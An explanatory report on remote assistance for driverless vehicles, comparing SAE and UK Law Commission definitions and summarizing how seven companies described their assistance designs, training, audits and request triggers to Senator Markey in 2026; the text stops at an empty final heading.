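# Remote assistance for driverless vehicles and its effect on safety

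## How does remote assistance differ from remote driving?

The software that drives a driverless vehicle occasionally encounters a situation it cannot resolve, such as unmapped roadworks, a parked truck blocking the only lane, or an unidentified object on the road. The vehicle can then ask a distant person for help over a wireless link. In remote assistance, that person gives information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person does some or all of the driving. Most American fleets rely on remote assistance, and a few also allow remote driving.

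The difference matters for safety because it determines whether the vehicle or a person has to brake. If a child steps into the road, a vehicle that only receives advice must detect the child and stop by itself, whereas a remote driver must see the child on a screen and send the braking command over the same link that carries the video.

### What the vehicle does by itself

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE, a professional body of engineers, prepared this edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. Use of the definitions is voluntary.

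An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and J3016 divides it into six parts:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the road, which means detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
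- carrying out that response
- planning maneuvers
- making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures

The driving task includes monitoring the road, even when nobody touches a control, but not choosing the destination or departure time. Most of the trouble over definitions arises because monitoring counts as part of the task.

J3016 also ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 the ADS does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its operational design domain, the places, weather and other conditions it was designed for. If something breaks, or the vehicle is about to leave those conditions, the Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The driving action used to reach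 it, the minimal risk maneuver, may take the vehicle off the road or just stop it in its lane.

### The SAE definitions

J3016 defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a remotely located human to a vehicle in driverless operation. It is meant to let the trip continue when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still performs the complete dynamic driving task and any fallback to a minimal risk condition. The human may give the ADS a revised goal or task, but choosing the vehicle's next destination counts as dispatching, even if the same employee does both.

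SAE International gives two examples of remote assistance. In one, a vehicle reaches unannounced construction and reports that it cannot get past, and the remote assistant supplies a new path around the site. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Both vehicles could already stop on their own, so in principle the assistant just gets them moving again. But an assistant who mistakes a solid object for an empty bag would be instructing the vehicle to drive into it.

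In remote driving, a remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task, or the fallback, in real time. Even someone who only brakes the vehicle remotely is therefore driving it. The remote driver performs or completes the monitoring of the road and the response to it, and can overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Merely influencing the vehicle does not count as remote driving under J3016, which excludes a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a stop sign and a motorist who flashes headlamps to invite overtaking.

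Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, explained the difference in an interview with SAE International. In her example, a double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless vehicle's lane, and the driverless vehicle can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. If a person in the operations center steers it past using a joystick and the vehicle's cameras, that is remote driving, and Wendling would class the vehicle as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass on its own, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4. Remote driving doesn't seem to always imply Level 3, however, because J3016 includes an example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down and parks, after which a remote driver returns it to its yard.

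The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group affiliated with SAE, also uses direct control to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). When a vehicle encounters circumstances beyond those its designers planned for, the ADS brings it to a minimal risk condition, and the vehicle can request help. The AVSC calls the conditions that prompt a request "triggers". The remote assistant may then offer guidance, suggestions or recommendations, "without direct control of the vehicle". The best practice also covers training and the data that an assistant might use, and one of its stated aims is to clear up confusion between remote assistance and remote driving.

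### The British test

Britain draws the line earlier. Its test comes from the Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), written as advice to the government by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales. The definition is a working one for the reforms that the Commission proposed, and it did not by itself change the law. A driver is an individual who does any of three things:

- steers
- brakes, releases a brake or accelerates
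- monitors the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" in its driving

A remote assistant does not count as a remote driver because the assistant only advises the vehicle to make a maneuver and does not monitor as a remote driver does. Many people may look at screens in a control room without driving, for instance to plan routes or look after passengers.

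English courts already set a low threshold for calling someone a driver. The Commission cites the case of a drunk man who sat in a car with its steering locked, released the parking brake and rolled 30 feet. The court convicted him of driving under the influence. The Commission thought the threshold should be just as low for automated vehicles. Otherwise, if a person did only a fraction of the driving, the vehicle would not be self-driving, but nobody would be legally responsible for driving it.

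In 2022 the Commission proposed to count a person as monitoring a vehicle only if they would respond by steering, braking or accelerating. Oxbotica, a software developer, objected. It described a remote worker who must flag obstacles that the vehicle's perception system has missed, but who has no driving controls. The vehicle could not drive safely without the worker, so it would not qualify as self-driving. Because it would also have no driver, the Commission's earlier recommendations would have banned it. The Commission therefore widened the final clause on monitoring so that the response can be any input that causes the vehicle to change speed or direction.

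In its March 2022 vocabulary, the British Standards Institution (BSI) adapted SAE's definitions. Soon after the Commission's advice, BSI released version 5.0 in April 2023, which adapts its definition of remote driving from that advice, including the clause on monitoring (BSI, 2023). Its definition of remote assistance excludes the dynamic driving task, fallback and "any immediate safety critical interventions".

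The two traditions also define "remote" differently. Under SAE's definition, a remote driver can stand beside the car with a key fob or even sit in its back seat. The Commission's scheme covers only a driver who is outside the vehicle and its trailer and needs cameras or other aids to see some safety-critical part of the scene. It would cover a safety driver who follows in a second car and relies on a video feed to see the road in front of the first.

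### Three jobs under both tests

Under both tests, a person who does part of the driving task is driving, and monitoring is part of that task. J3016 assigns roles according to the system's design, so if the ADS performs the whole task, including monitoring, a human who also watches has not taken over any of it. The Commission's test depends on what the human is watching for. Oxbotica's flagger counts as a driver in Britain but is a doubtful case under J3016, because the flagger does some of the detecting in real time but can neither operate the vehicle nor overrule the ADS.

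The table applies both tests to three simple jobs.

| Job | SAE International | Law Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a yes/no question, such as whether an object is safe to drive over | Remote assistance | Advice, not driving |
| Suggesting a path | Remote assistance, if the ADS does all the driving along the path | Advice, if the ADS makes its own decision and the person is not standing by to intervene |
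| Watching a live feed with a stop button | Depends on what the button does and whether the ADS needs the watcher | Driving, if the person watches in order to stop the vehicle in an emergency |

The Law Commission distinguishes driving a vehicle from advising it, and treats advice as input that the vehicle takes into account before it decides on a safe path for itself. Oxbotica replied that electronics sit between the driver and the wheels in any modern car, so even a person in the driving seat is "only advising electronic systems". The Commission accepted that the distinction can blur, and left the courts to decide it as a matter of "fact and degree".

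*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies the job by where the vehicle's software processes the human input. The job is assistance if the input goes to the stages that sense the surroundings or plan the movement, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The operator's equipment does not affect the classification, so a person could turn a steering wheel to show how to get around an object, and this would still be assistance if the software treated the gesture as information.

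This rule is cleaner, but it does not keep assistants out of safety-critical work. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant may tell a vehicle that an area is drivable when the ADS has detected an object there and would have stayed out. The advice can cause the ADS to disregard the object and operate outside its operational design domain, where it can no longer avoid collisions reliably. Shi and colleagues therefore want the assistant to monitor continuously in such cases. An assistant who monitors in order to stop the vehicle at once is a driver under the British test, even though suggesting the path still counts as assistance under the rule based on the route of the data.

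The tests disagree most about the stop button. In its overview of the advice, the Law Commission (2023) considers a very similar case, in which automation steers while a remote person monitors the road and applies an emergency brake if a hazard arises. It concludes that the person is driving. The person is driving as soon as they start monitoring, so failing to press the button might amount to careless or dangerous driving.

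Under J3016, whether a remote watcher with a stop button is driving depends on how the system is engineered. If the vehicle cannot detect every hazard it should and relies on the watcher to fill the gap, the watcher is a remote driver, much like the owner in one of SAE International's examples, who holds down a key-fob button while a car parks itself and releases the button when a dog runs into the car's path. If the automated driving system (ADS) needs no watcher but the button works the brakes directly, pressing it is real-time braking and therefore remote driving. If the button only asks a Level 4 ADS for a minimal risk condition, the watcher is not driving, because J3016 allows a user to make that request and the ADS still does the driving until the vehicle has stopped.

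This last version is hard to call remote assistance either, since a stop does not help a trip continue. A 2025 paper by Wolf and colleagues put safe stops in a separate class, "remote intervention", along with releasing a waiting vehicle and sounding its horn. Shi and colleagues count at least some of these actions as assistance, giving the example of an assistant who deactivates a defective vehicle. The transport research company TRL told the Law Commission that if the minimal risk maneuver is simply an emergency stop, advising it looks very similar to braking. That seems right, and it means that two actions with different names under J3016 can be the same sudden stop to other road users.

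### Why "teleoperation" misleads

Many sources use "teleoperation", which can mean remote driving alone or both remote driving and remote assistance. J3016 does not use the word because the literature defines it inconsistently. The review by Shi and colleagues uses it for every kind of remote operation, while a 2022 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues equates it, in its strict sense, with remote driving. The 5G Automotive Association, an industry body, uses "tele-operated driving" under "indirect control" for what SAE would call remote assistance, even though the ADS does the driving. In robotics, a "teleoperator" is the machine. A statement that a fleet "uses teleoperation" therefore does not specify whether a remote human or the ADS steers and brakes.

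### Have the definitions changed since?

SAE and ISO have not replaced their 2021 wording, though a revision is under way. SAE International still listed the April 2021 edition in March 2026. ISO's equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was still the published version in July, and BSI's catalogue listed it as current but under review in September 2026. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to a project entry of the same title at DIN, the German standards body. The consortium behind the 2023 best practice has since added SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants.

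BSI's change of April 2023 is the only real revision so far, and it has not replaced SAE's wording elsewhere in Europe. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats SAE's definition as the "current consensus". It cites BSI's version 5.0 as a source, although BSI had by then adopted the Law Commission's test.

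## What happens after a vehicle asks for help?

Under SAE's definitions, the ADS keeps driving throughout remote assistance, but each company decides what its vehicles send, who replies, and what the ADS does with the reply. Outsiders learn about those choices mostly from the companies. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven of them 14 questions: Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on passenger vehicles. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and officials from the other six had replied by 26 March. The companies described designs and procedures but gave very few results, so their statements about how a vehicle behaves are still only claims.

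Tesla lets its remote operators take direct control at low speed as a last resort. The other six companies described remote assistance, although Waymo has also built a tool for slowly moving a stopped vehicle off a fast road. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

### From the request to the maneuver

The ADS asks for help when it meets something it cannot interpret with enough confidence. Waymo's public explainer *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a vehicle approaching a construction site where an unusual arrangement of cones could mean that a lane shifts or closes. The vehicle asks a remote assistant which lane the cones close. Motional's undated article *Smart Choices* adds that a vehicle may also need help when something blocks a sensor, or when the only way forward would break a traffic rule, such as the ban on crossing a lane divider.

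Nobody prompts the vehicle to ask for help, so remote assistance depends on the automated driving system detecting when it is uncertain. Philip Koopman, who teaches engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He thinks frequent requests might make a fleet expensive to run but are not a safety problem. He would worry about a vehicle that misreads the scene and drives on without asking.

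The companies differ on what the vehicle does while it waits. Motional's vehicles come to a safe stop, and Motional told Markey that most exchanges happen while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's vehicles keep making their own decisions as new information arrives, and the scene may change in a way that removes the problem. Waymo says in its letter that the ADS resolves "a vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. It also says that a vehicle may ask for more context even when the ADS could confidently proceed, and calls this a safety redundancy.

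Many of Waymo's requests seem to be for second opinions that the vehicle can drive on without, but others keep it stopped until someone responds. In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait at the intersection until someone deals with the request. Waymo did not tell Markey how many of its requests are of each kind, and the company itself may find this hard to determine. It told the Commission that, without an expert's review of each long stop, it cannot always be certain that the vehicle needed the assistance it received.

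The vehicle sends its question together with views of the scene. Waymo's assistants see live feeds from the exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional rendering of what the vehicle detects. Zoox says its tool also shows the assistant the sounds the ADS detects and its planned next action. Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan along with the context. Its assistants have no access to cabin cameras or audio. Seeing the software's interpretation alongside the video helps the assistant notice what the ADS has missed or misinterpreted.

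Software then matches the request to a person. Waymo keeps its assistants in a common pool and gives each request only to someone certified for that type. When the vehicle proceeds, the assistant returns to the pool, and the next request may come from another vehicle. Assistants therefore usually haven't been following the scene before a request arrives. A driver can take in roadworks while approaching them, whereas an assistant relies on the live views and the rewind function. Waymo's Event Response Team, a more senior group that works only in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

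Motional says in an undated engineering article that when several vehicles need help at once, it gives priority to crashes and to scenes with emergency vehicles. It also considers whether the vehicle has a passenger, how long it has been stuck, and whether it has just stopped in a traffic jam. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are, and says that if necessary it will call in more of them, move sessions to another center, or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

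Waymo says a vehicle's request is answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the signal's round trip and the time the assistant needs to look and respond. It did not give a worst case, although Markey had asked for one. Motional also aims to respond within seconds but acknowledges that a vehicle may wait a minute when the scene is particularly tricky.

Motional's vehicles then check the maneuver again onboard before they move, because a pedestrian can step off the curb within a few seconds. If the path has become unsafe, the vehicle stays where it is and works with the remote assistant to find another. If they cannot find one, the vehicle remains in a minimal risk condition and Motional may send field staff. Waymo also has a roadside crew that can retrieve a vehicle manually.

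### What an assistant can tell a vehicle

The simplest input is an answer to a yes/no question, as in the dark signal example. Waymo's assistants also check whether a vehicle is occupied or clean and confirm whether a collision has taken place. The ADS is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not anyone confirms it.

An assistant may instead approve a plan that the vehicle has worked out. Motional says that a stopped vehicle has usually generated several options already and needs help choosing among them. Approval can also permit the vehicle to go beyond its usual limits. May Mobility told Markey that its assistants suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". In the AVSC's main example, as AutoVision News reported it, temporary lane lines lead onto a road shoulder where the vehicle may not normally drive. The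 vehicle asks for confirmation, and the assistant replies that it may follow the lines.

Motional has not explained how far this permission extends, though the answer matters a good deal for safety. Its vehicles ask for help when the only path would break a traffic rule, but they also reject any suggested maneuver that breaks driving rules, such as mounting a curb or cutting across a parking lot. Presumably a human can approve breaking some rules but not others.

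A third kind of input is a label describing the scene. When a Waymo assistant marks a lane as closed, the ADS plans its own way around the closure. The assistant can also go a little further and request a particular lane. Aurora gave a comparable example in an earlier article about its trucks' driving system. A vehicle stops at a junction and waits. A specialist sees on the cameras that a traffic guard is waving everyone down another street and tells the vehicle to take that route. The vehicle's driving system determines when to turn.

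The most detailed input is a suggested path. Waymo reserves it for the most complex scenes, while Motional lists path drawing among the tools its assistants use most. In a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*, a Zoox technician sees the request in a small colored window on the screen and uses a mouse to draw a new route around a construction zone. *Vehicle Control and Guidance* (Caldwell, Gogna and colleagues, 2020), a Zoox patent application, describes a vehicle that requests guidance when a scene violates one of its operating constraints. It receives waypoints, which may include the direction it should face at each. The application does not prove that Zoox built the system this way, but the company's job notice for a *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance* also describes feeding human guidance into the planning algorithms, much like input from another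 sensor.

The ADS can check some of these inputs more easily than others. It can compare a drawn path with the objects its sensors detect and reject the path if something is in the way. When an assistant says that a lane is open, the ADS has much less information to check this against, because it requested help when it could not reliably interpret the situation itself. Its sensors may confirm that the lane is empty without showing whether traffic is allowed to use it.

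### How six companies describe their designs

The table sets out what the companies wrote to Markey, with Waymo's types of input taken from its explainer as well.

| Company | What the assistant may give | What the ADS does with it | Watching between requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers, lane labels or requests, a suggested path | Uses, delays or rejects it | No continuous monitoring |
| Zoox | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | Determines whether and how to carry it out | A team monitors the fleet, but assistants join in only on request |
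| Motional | Approval of the vehicle's plan, or an alternative path | Checks the surroundings at the moment of execution and does not proceed if it detects a risk | Monitors the connection; watching of the road not described |
| May Mobility | Approval of the vehicle's proposal, or a suggestion | Must validate it, and can reject, adjust or delay it | Not described |
| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | Overrides input that could create a risk | Mentions assistants who "supervise" vehicles, without details |
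| Aurora | Information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure | Acts on it only if and when it finds a safe way to do so | Specialists respond to requests from trucks |

At all six companies, the assistant advises and the ADS makes the final decision. The companies differ more in who makes the first proposal. At May Mobility and Motional, the vehicle often proposes a plan and the assistant reviews it. When a Waymo or Zoox assistant draws a path, the assistant may introduce a new error. But an assistant who reviews one sound proposal after another may stop looking closely. None of the six companies told Markey how often assistants reject a proposal.

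Motional is moving further toward having its assistants review paths instead of drawing them. It records the paths that assistants draw, along with what the vehicle perceived at the time, and uses them to train a model that can recommend a path in the next similar scene, which the assistant would then approve. Motional treats a path that got a vehicle through as a proven solution, but one success doesn't show that the path was good, because a vehicle can also get through on a poor path if nobody happens to be in the way.

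The companies' accounts of how their staff monitor vehicles are harder to compare. Aurora likens its specialists to the dispatchers who support human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end and a Waymo assistant does not follow any vehicle. Zoox told Markey that its guidance team "monitors" the robotaxis, but also said that assistants are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. Both statements can be true if the team watches maps and status alerts and opens the cameras only when a request arrives, though Zoox did not say whether it works this way.

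Under the Law Commission's test, someone who watches a vehicle in order to intervene immediately is driving it. None of the six companies described anyone doing this. Motional comes closest, because its assistants may direct a vehicle to move or stop safely at an emergency scene while they assess the situation. Even then, the exchange starts with a request for help, and the ADS carries out the maneuver.

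In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey observed that, at the time of its inquiry, Motional's vehicles typically still had a person on board to supervise them. That person provided a safeguard that a driverless Waymo lacks.

### The cyclist in Waymo's video

Waymo's 2024 explainer supports the company's claims about the onboard check with a video, which Waymo also described in a footnote to its letter. In the video, a remote assistant suggests a route, but the vehicle waits because the ADS has detected a bicyclist who will soon be in that path. When the road clears, the vehicle backs up to make room. The assistant then proposes merging back onto the road, and the vehicle does so.

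For this to work, the ADS had to detect the cyclist, predict where the cyclist would ride, compare the prediction with the suggested path, and act on the result rather than the suggestion. The assistant may not have made a mistake, because a sensible path can still be unsafe for the next few seconds. The vehicle delayed the maneuver instead of refusing it, and finished only after the assistant made another proposal, so real exchanges can take more than one question and answer.

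This is a fairly favorable case for the software, and Waymo chose the clip. The check relies on detecting and avoiding cyclists, which any ADS has to do even when no one is advising it. The video does not show what happens when the assistant is wrong about something the ADS cannot judge. Markey's office doubts that the check is dependable in such cases, because a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo says it validates the refusal of unsafe paths in every software release, but it gave no results with that statement.

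### Training, shifts and fatigue

When a reply is hard for the vehicle to check, safety depends more on the person who gives it. Waymo requires its assistants to pass a certification test for each type of request before they answer it live. They attend lectures on the ADS, shadow experienced colleagues, and practice on simulations that replay real events. Assistants must recertify every six months. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo decertifies them immediately and requires remedial training before they return to live work.

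May Mobility's trainee remote assistants start with a bootcamp of several days and simulator tests. They then assist live vehicles, first on closed roads and later, under supervision, on public ones. Motional's program takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. Aurora combines coursework with shadowing and skill assessments, and has retrained some of its former truck drivers for the job. Zoox says it meets California's training requirements and audits its assistants' performance. Nuro mentions structured qualification programs but does not describe them.

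Licensing varies more than training. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driver's licenses, though Waymo says it trains them on local road rules. Markey's office objects that a foreign license is no substitute for an American driving test. Motional makes an exception for a few assistants who cannot get a license because of a physical disability. A license is only a rough sign of competence at this job, but the objection from Markey's office has some force when an assistant must interpret a signal or lane marking.

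The working hours vary widely:

- Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week.
- Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours, and one of them runs from 9 PM to 6 AM.
- May Mobility's assistants are on site for eight and a quarter hours and actively working for just under seven, with a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

Nuro and Zoox described fatigue programs or regular breaks but gave no hours. At Waymo an assistant who feels tired can log out, and the system reassigns the work. May Mobility's assistants fill in a questionnaire before each shift about whether they are rested and sober, and the company removes anyone who becomes too tired to continue. Aurora gives its specialists fatigue training and forbids retaliation against those who report fatigue. The longest shift is not necessarily the most tiring, because watching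 for a truck's occasional request at night is different work from answering a stream of questions from city robotaxis. None of the companies gave error rates by hour of the shift, which would help show whether their schedules are safe.

Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time. Motional counts completed exchanges and measures how long it takes to connect and to resolve a request. Neither company gave Markey its scores. Speed matters when a stopped vehicle may be blocking a lane, but a person under time pressure may look less carefully.

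### What TÜV SÜD examined at Waymo

One outside organization, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD, has examined a remote assistance program in operation. Waymo (2025) announced the completed audit of its program in *Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs*. The auditors reviewed Waymo's training and implementation practices and spent several days at a facility observing training and daily work. Waymo told Markey that the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the assistants' activities met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The auditors concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC's 2023 best practice.

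This review is better evidence than a company's own description, particularly on whether assistants follow the written procedures and whether anyone is secretly driving the cars remotely. But its results reach the public through Waymo, whose accounts contain no findings on how long vehicles wait, how often assistants give correct advice, or whether assistance prevents or causes crashes. A separate TÜV SÜD audit also reviewed process, covering how Waymo manages its safety case, the formal argument that its vehicles are safe enough for public roads.

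The auditors' conclusion doesn't show how often remote assistants make mistakes. The standard they used, the 2023 best practice, is 25 pages long, and SAE International describes the process in it as high-level. A company could follow it faithfully whether its assistants misread one scene in fifty or one in five thousand, and the audit result would look the same. Darcyne Foldenauer, the consortium's director, told AutoVision News that its best practices are deliberately open so that any manufacturer, developer or fleet operator can use them. The industry also wrote the standard for itself, and Aurora says it led the effort to define remote assistance. SAE International published the consortium's later guidance on training on 25 August 2026, too late for the auditors to use.

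## When do vehicles ask for help, and how often?

A driverless vehicle may ask for help when a truck is blocking its lane, a police officer is waving at it, or someone has to check whether the last passenger left the cabin dirty. The companies describe these situations fairly freely, but none of the seven that Markey questioned would say how often they arise.

### What prompts a request

Requests about driving can be sorted by what stops the ADS from going ahead alone. The ADS may fail to perceive something correctly, for example when low sun makes it detect an object that isn't there. It may perceive everything in the scene but be unable to interpret it. Or it may have a workable plan that its developer requires a human to approve. The examples in the table show that the same kind of place can produce all three problems.

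| Situation | Cannot perceive | Cannot interpret | May not decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane or obstacle | Whether an object is solid | Whether the truck ahead is parked or queueing | Whether to cross a solid line to pass |
| Roadworks | Where faint temporary markings run | Which lane the cones close | Whether to drive on the shoulder |
| Unusual traffic control | Whether a signal is dark or hidden by glare | What a traffic guard's gesture means | Whether to cross at a dark signal |
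| Emergency scene | Whether a wire or hose lies on the road | Which drivers an officer is directing | Whether to leave by a closed lane |
| School bus | Whether the stop sign is extended | Whether children are still boarding | Whether to move off again |
| Pickup area | Whether a car door is opening | Whether a line of cars is moving | Whether to go around the line |

The best public numbers on perception are old and only indirectly relevant. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) uses an analysis of reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles for December 2020 to November 2021. The reports covered 2,629 disengagements, or occasions when the ADS was switched off. Problems with object detection caused 708 of them, path planning 669, localization (the vehicle's estimate of its own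 position) 294, trajectory planning 254 and lane detection 157. Brecht and colleagues judged that a remote human could in principle resolve these five kinds of problem, which caused 79% of the disengagements, but not a failed actuator or a general software failure.

A disengagement differs from a request for assistance, in which the ADS keeps driving while it waits for advice. The California reports also rarely contain enough detail to reconstruct the scene. Brecht and colleagues therefore took example scenes from other publications and matched them to the causes: bad weather and misleading light for object detection, double-parked vehicles and puddles for path planning, and unmapped construction for lane detection.

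Interpretation is hardest where people direct traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveys publicly documented incidents in which automated vehicles stopped in bad places or failed to respond to people. It notes that an officer can overrule a traffic signal, halt vehicles in the middle of an intersection or wave them into an unusual lane. Human drivers recognize uniforms, gestures and barricades and adapt to the temporary rules. An ADS may detect the officer and still not treat the raised hand as overriding the green light.

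Emergency scenes add time pressure. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a Waymo vehicle attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance. Axios attributed this to the vehicle trying to do two things at once while the scene kept changing. Koopman told Axios that humans are good at muddling through new and very uncertain situations, where machine learning is at its worst.

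Tandon and colleagues sorted 11 such incidents by whether perception, planning or control had failed, and assigned several to two of these. The categories follow the parts of the software, so they don't distinguish failing to detect something from misunderstanding it. For instance, they list a vehicle that drove away from police officers during a stop under perception and control, though it may have detected the officers and misunderstood what they wanted. The list also includes vehicles that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. A vehicle asks for help only when it detects its own uncertainty, so a company's record of requests will probably miss some of its most dangerous situations.

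An ADS may also understand the scene completely but lack permission to act. *Remote Assistance*, a page by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives the example of crossing a solid line to overtake parked vehicles. Motional told Markey that in a congested pickup area, its assistant may suggest two lane changes in a row so that the vehicle can use an outer lane instead of waiting for traffic to clear. Waiting would be safe and legal, so the request mainly saves time. The number of requests for permission also depends on company policy. A developer could eliminate many of them in one software update by letting the ADS decide for itself, without improving the vehicle's driving.

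A vehicle that encounters a school bus has to both perceive and interpret the scene, and a wrong answer from a remote assistant matters more than usual. Markey's office cited a case in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

### Requests that have nothing to do with driving

Some requests, such as Waymo's occupancy and cleanliness checks, concern the cabin. At Tesla, either the rider or the ADS can ask for help. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, the company's remote operators can, among other things, talk with riders over two-way audio, lock and unlock doors, reboot systems and change the destination.

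Researchers usually distinguish help with driving from other remote assistance. Brecht and colleagues call the other tasks "mission-related" and include talking to passengers, checking for obstructed doors and adjusting the air conditioning. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) collects the tasks of a control center from the literature and divides them between a remote operator and a fleet manager.

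Cabin problems can still be urgent. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who was riding home late when firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK. The incident was unrelated to the vehicle's ability to drive. If a company counted cabin checks together with questions about lanes and obstacles, its total would overstate how often the ADS needs help with driving.

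### Catalogs of scenarios

Several research groups have tried to list the situations that might require a remote human to step in. *A Helping Human Hand* (2022), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, catalogs them for automated public transport. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, by Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026), reports that this catalog contains 74 realistic cases. *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* groups by theme the examples given in interviews by 14 specialists in teleoperation, its term for remote human intervention in general. Tener, Lanir and Boker (2025) mention road construction, broken traffic lights and busy intersections as typical problems, which agrees well with what the companies describe.

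These catalogs are useful for designing an assistant's screen or deciding what to practice in training, but much less useful for estimating how often each situation occurs. A catalog lists a double-parked van and a flooded underpass once each, even if a fleet meets the first every hour and the second every winter. Interviewed experts may also remember strange cases better than routine ones.

### How Motional's mix of requests changed

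Motional was the only company to give Markey figures on what its vehicles ask about. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved getting around unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, which Motional credits to better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles.

These percentages describe the mix of interactions, not their rate. Suppose that Motional's vehicles had 1,000 remote interactions over some fixed distance in 2022, of which 900 concerned static obstacles and 100 concerned everything else. The later share of 6% fits very different histories:

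- If the other interactions stayed at 100, static obstacles fell to about 6 and the total fell by 89%.
- If the total stayed at 1,000, static obstacles fell to 60 and the other interactions rose from 100 to 940.
- If static obstacles stayed at 900, the total rose to 15,000.

The last of these is hard to believe, since the other interactions would have to become 141 times as common. So Motional's vehicles almost certainly ask about static obstacles less often per mile than they used to, and the company's explanation is plausible. But we can't tell from the figures whether the vehicles need less help overall. Motional may also have changed where its vehicles drive since 2022, which would alter the mix of interactions even if the software had stayed the same.

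### Why the companies withhold the rate

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their vehicles request remote assistance, per mile or per trip, or what share of sessions lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan.

The most common reason companies gave for withholding the rate was commercial secrecy. Waymo wrote that competitors could use the figures to see how its engineering was progressing and how it planned to grow. Tesla and May Mobility also cited trade secrets or confidential business information, and Nuro added that details could weaken security or privacy. Interiano said that the frequency varies and that Aurora is confident in its procedures, but he called the operational details proprietary and offered Markey's office a briefing that would protect them. In their letters, Motional and Zoox gave neither a rate nor a specific reason for omitting it.

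May Mobility and Waymo also argued that the numbers would mislead people. May Mobility said its rate changes continually as the technology improves and companies have no standard way of measuring such rates. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how well its ADS performs, because the ADS resolves most requests before an assistant answers. Waymo added that improvements to the ADS have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, but gave no figures for this either.

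The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that frequent human help undermines the companies' claims of autonomy, and that lawmakers and the public can't understand the safety risks without figures on how often vehicles ask for help. It was most concerned about Tesla, whose remote operators can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour.

The objection about comparability has some merit, because one company might count every request, another only those that a person answers, and a third might include cabin checks. But a company could publish its definition with its number. Waymo's argument that raw request counts are uninformative is weaker still, because Markey had also asked for the share of sessions that change what the vehicle does, which would leave out the questions the ADS resolved by itself. Waymo evidently has the data, since it told Markey that it tracks requests by city, time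 of day and mileage to plan its staffing.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding request rates, since they help competitors estimate how much labor a fleet needs. But it doesn't justify withholding them from everyone outside the company, because a regulator could receive them in confidence.

### What Waymo's staffing implies

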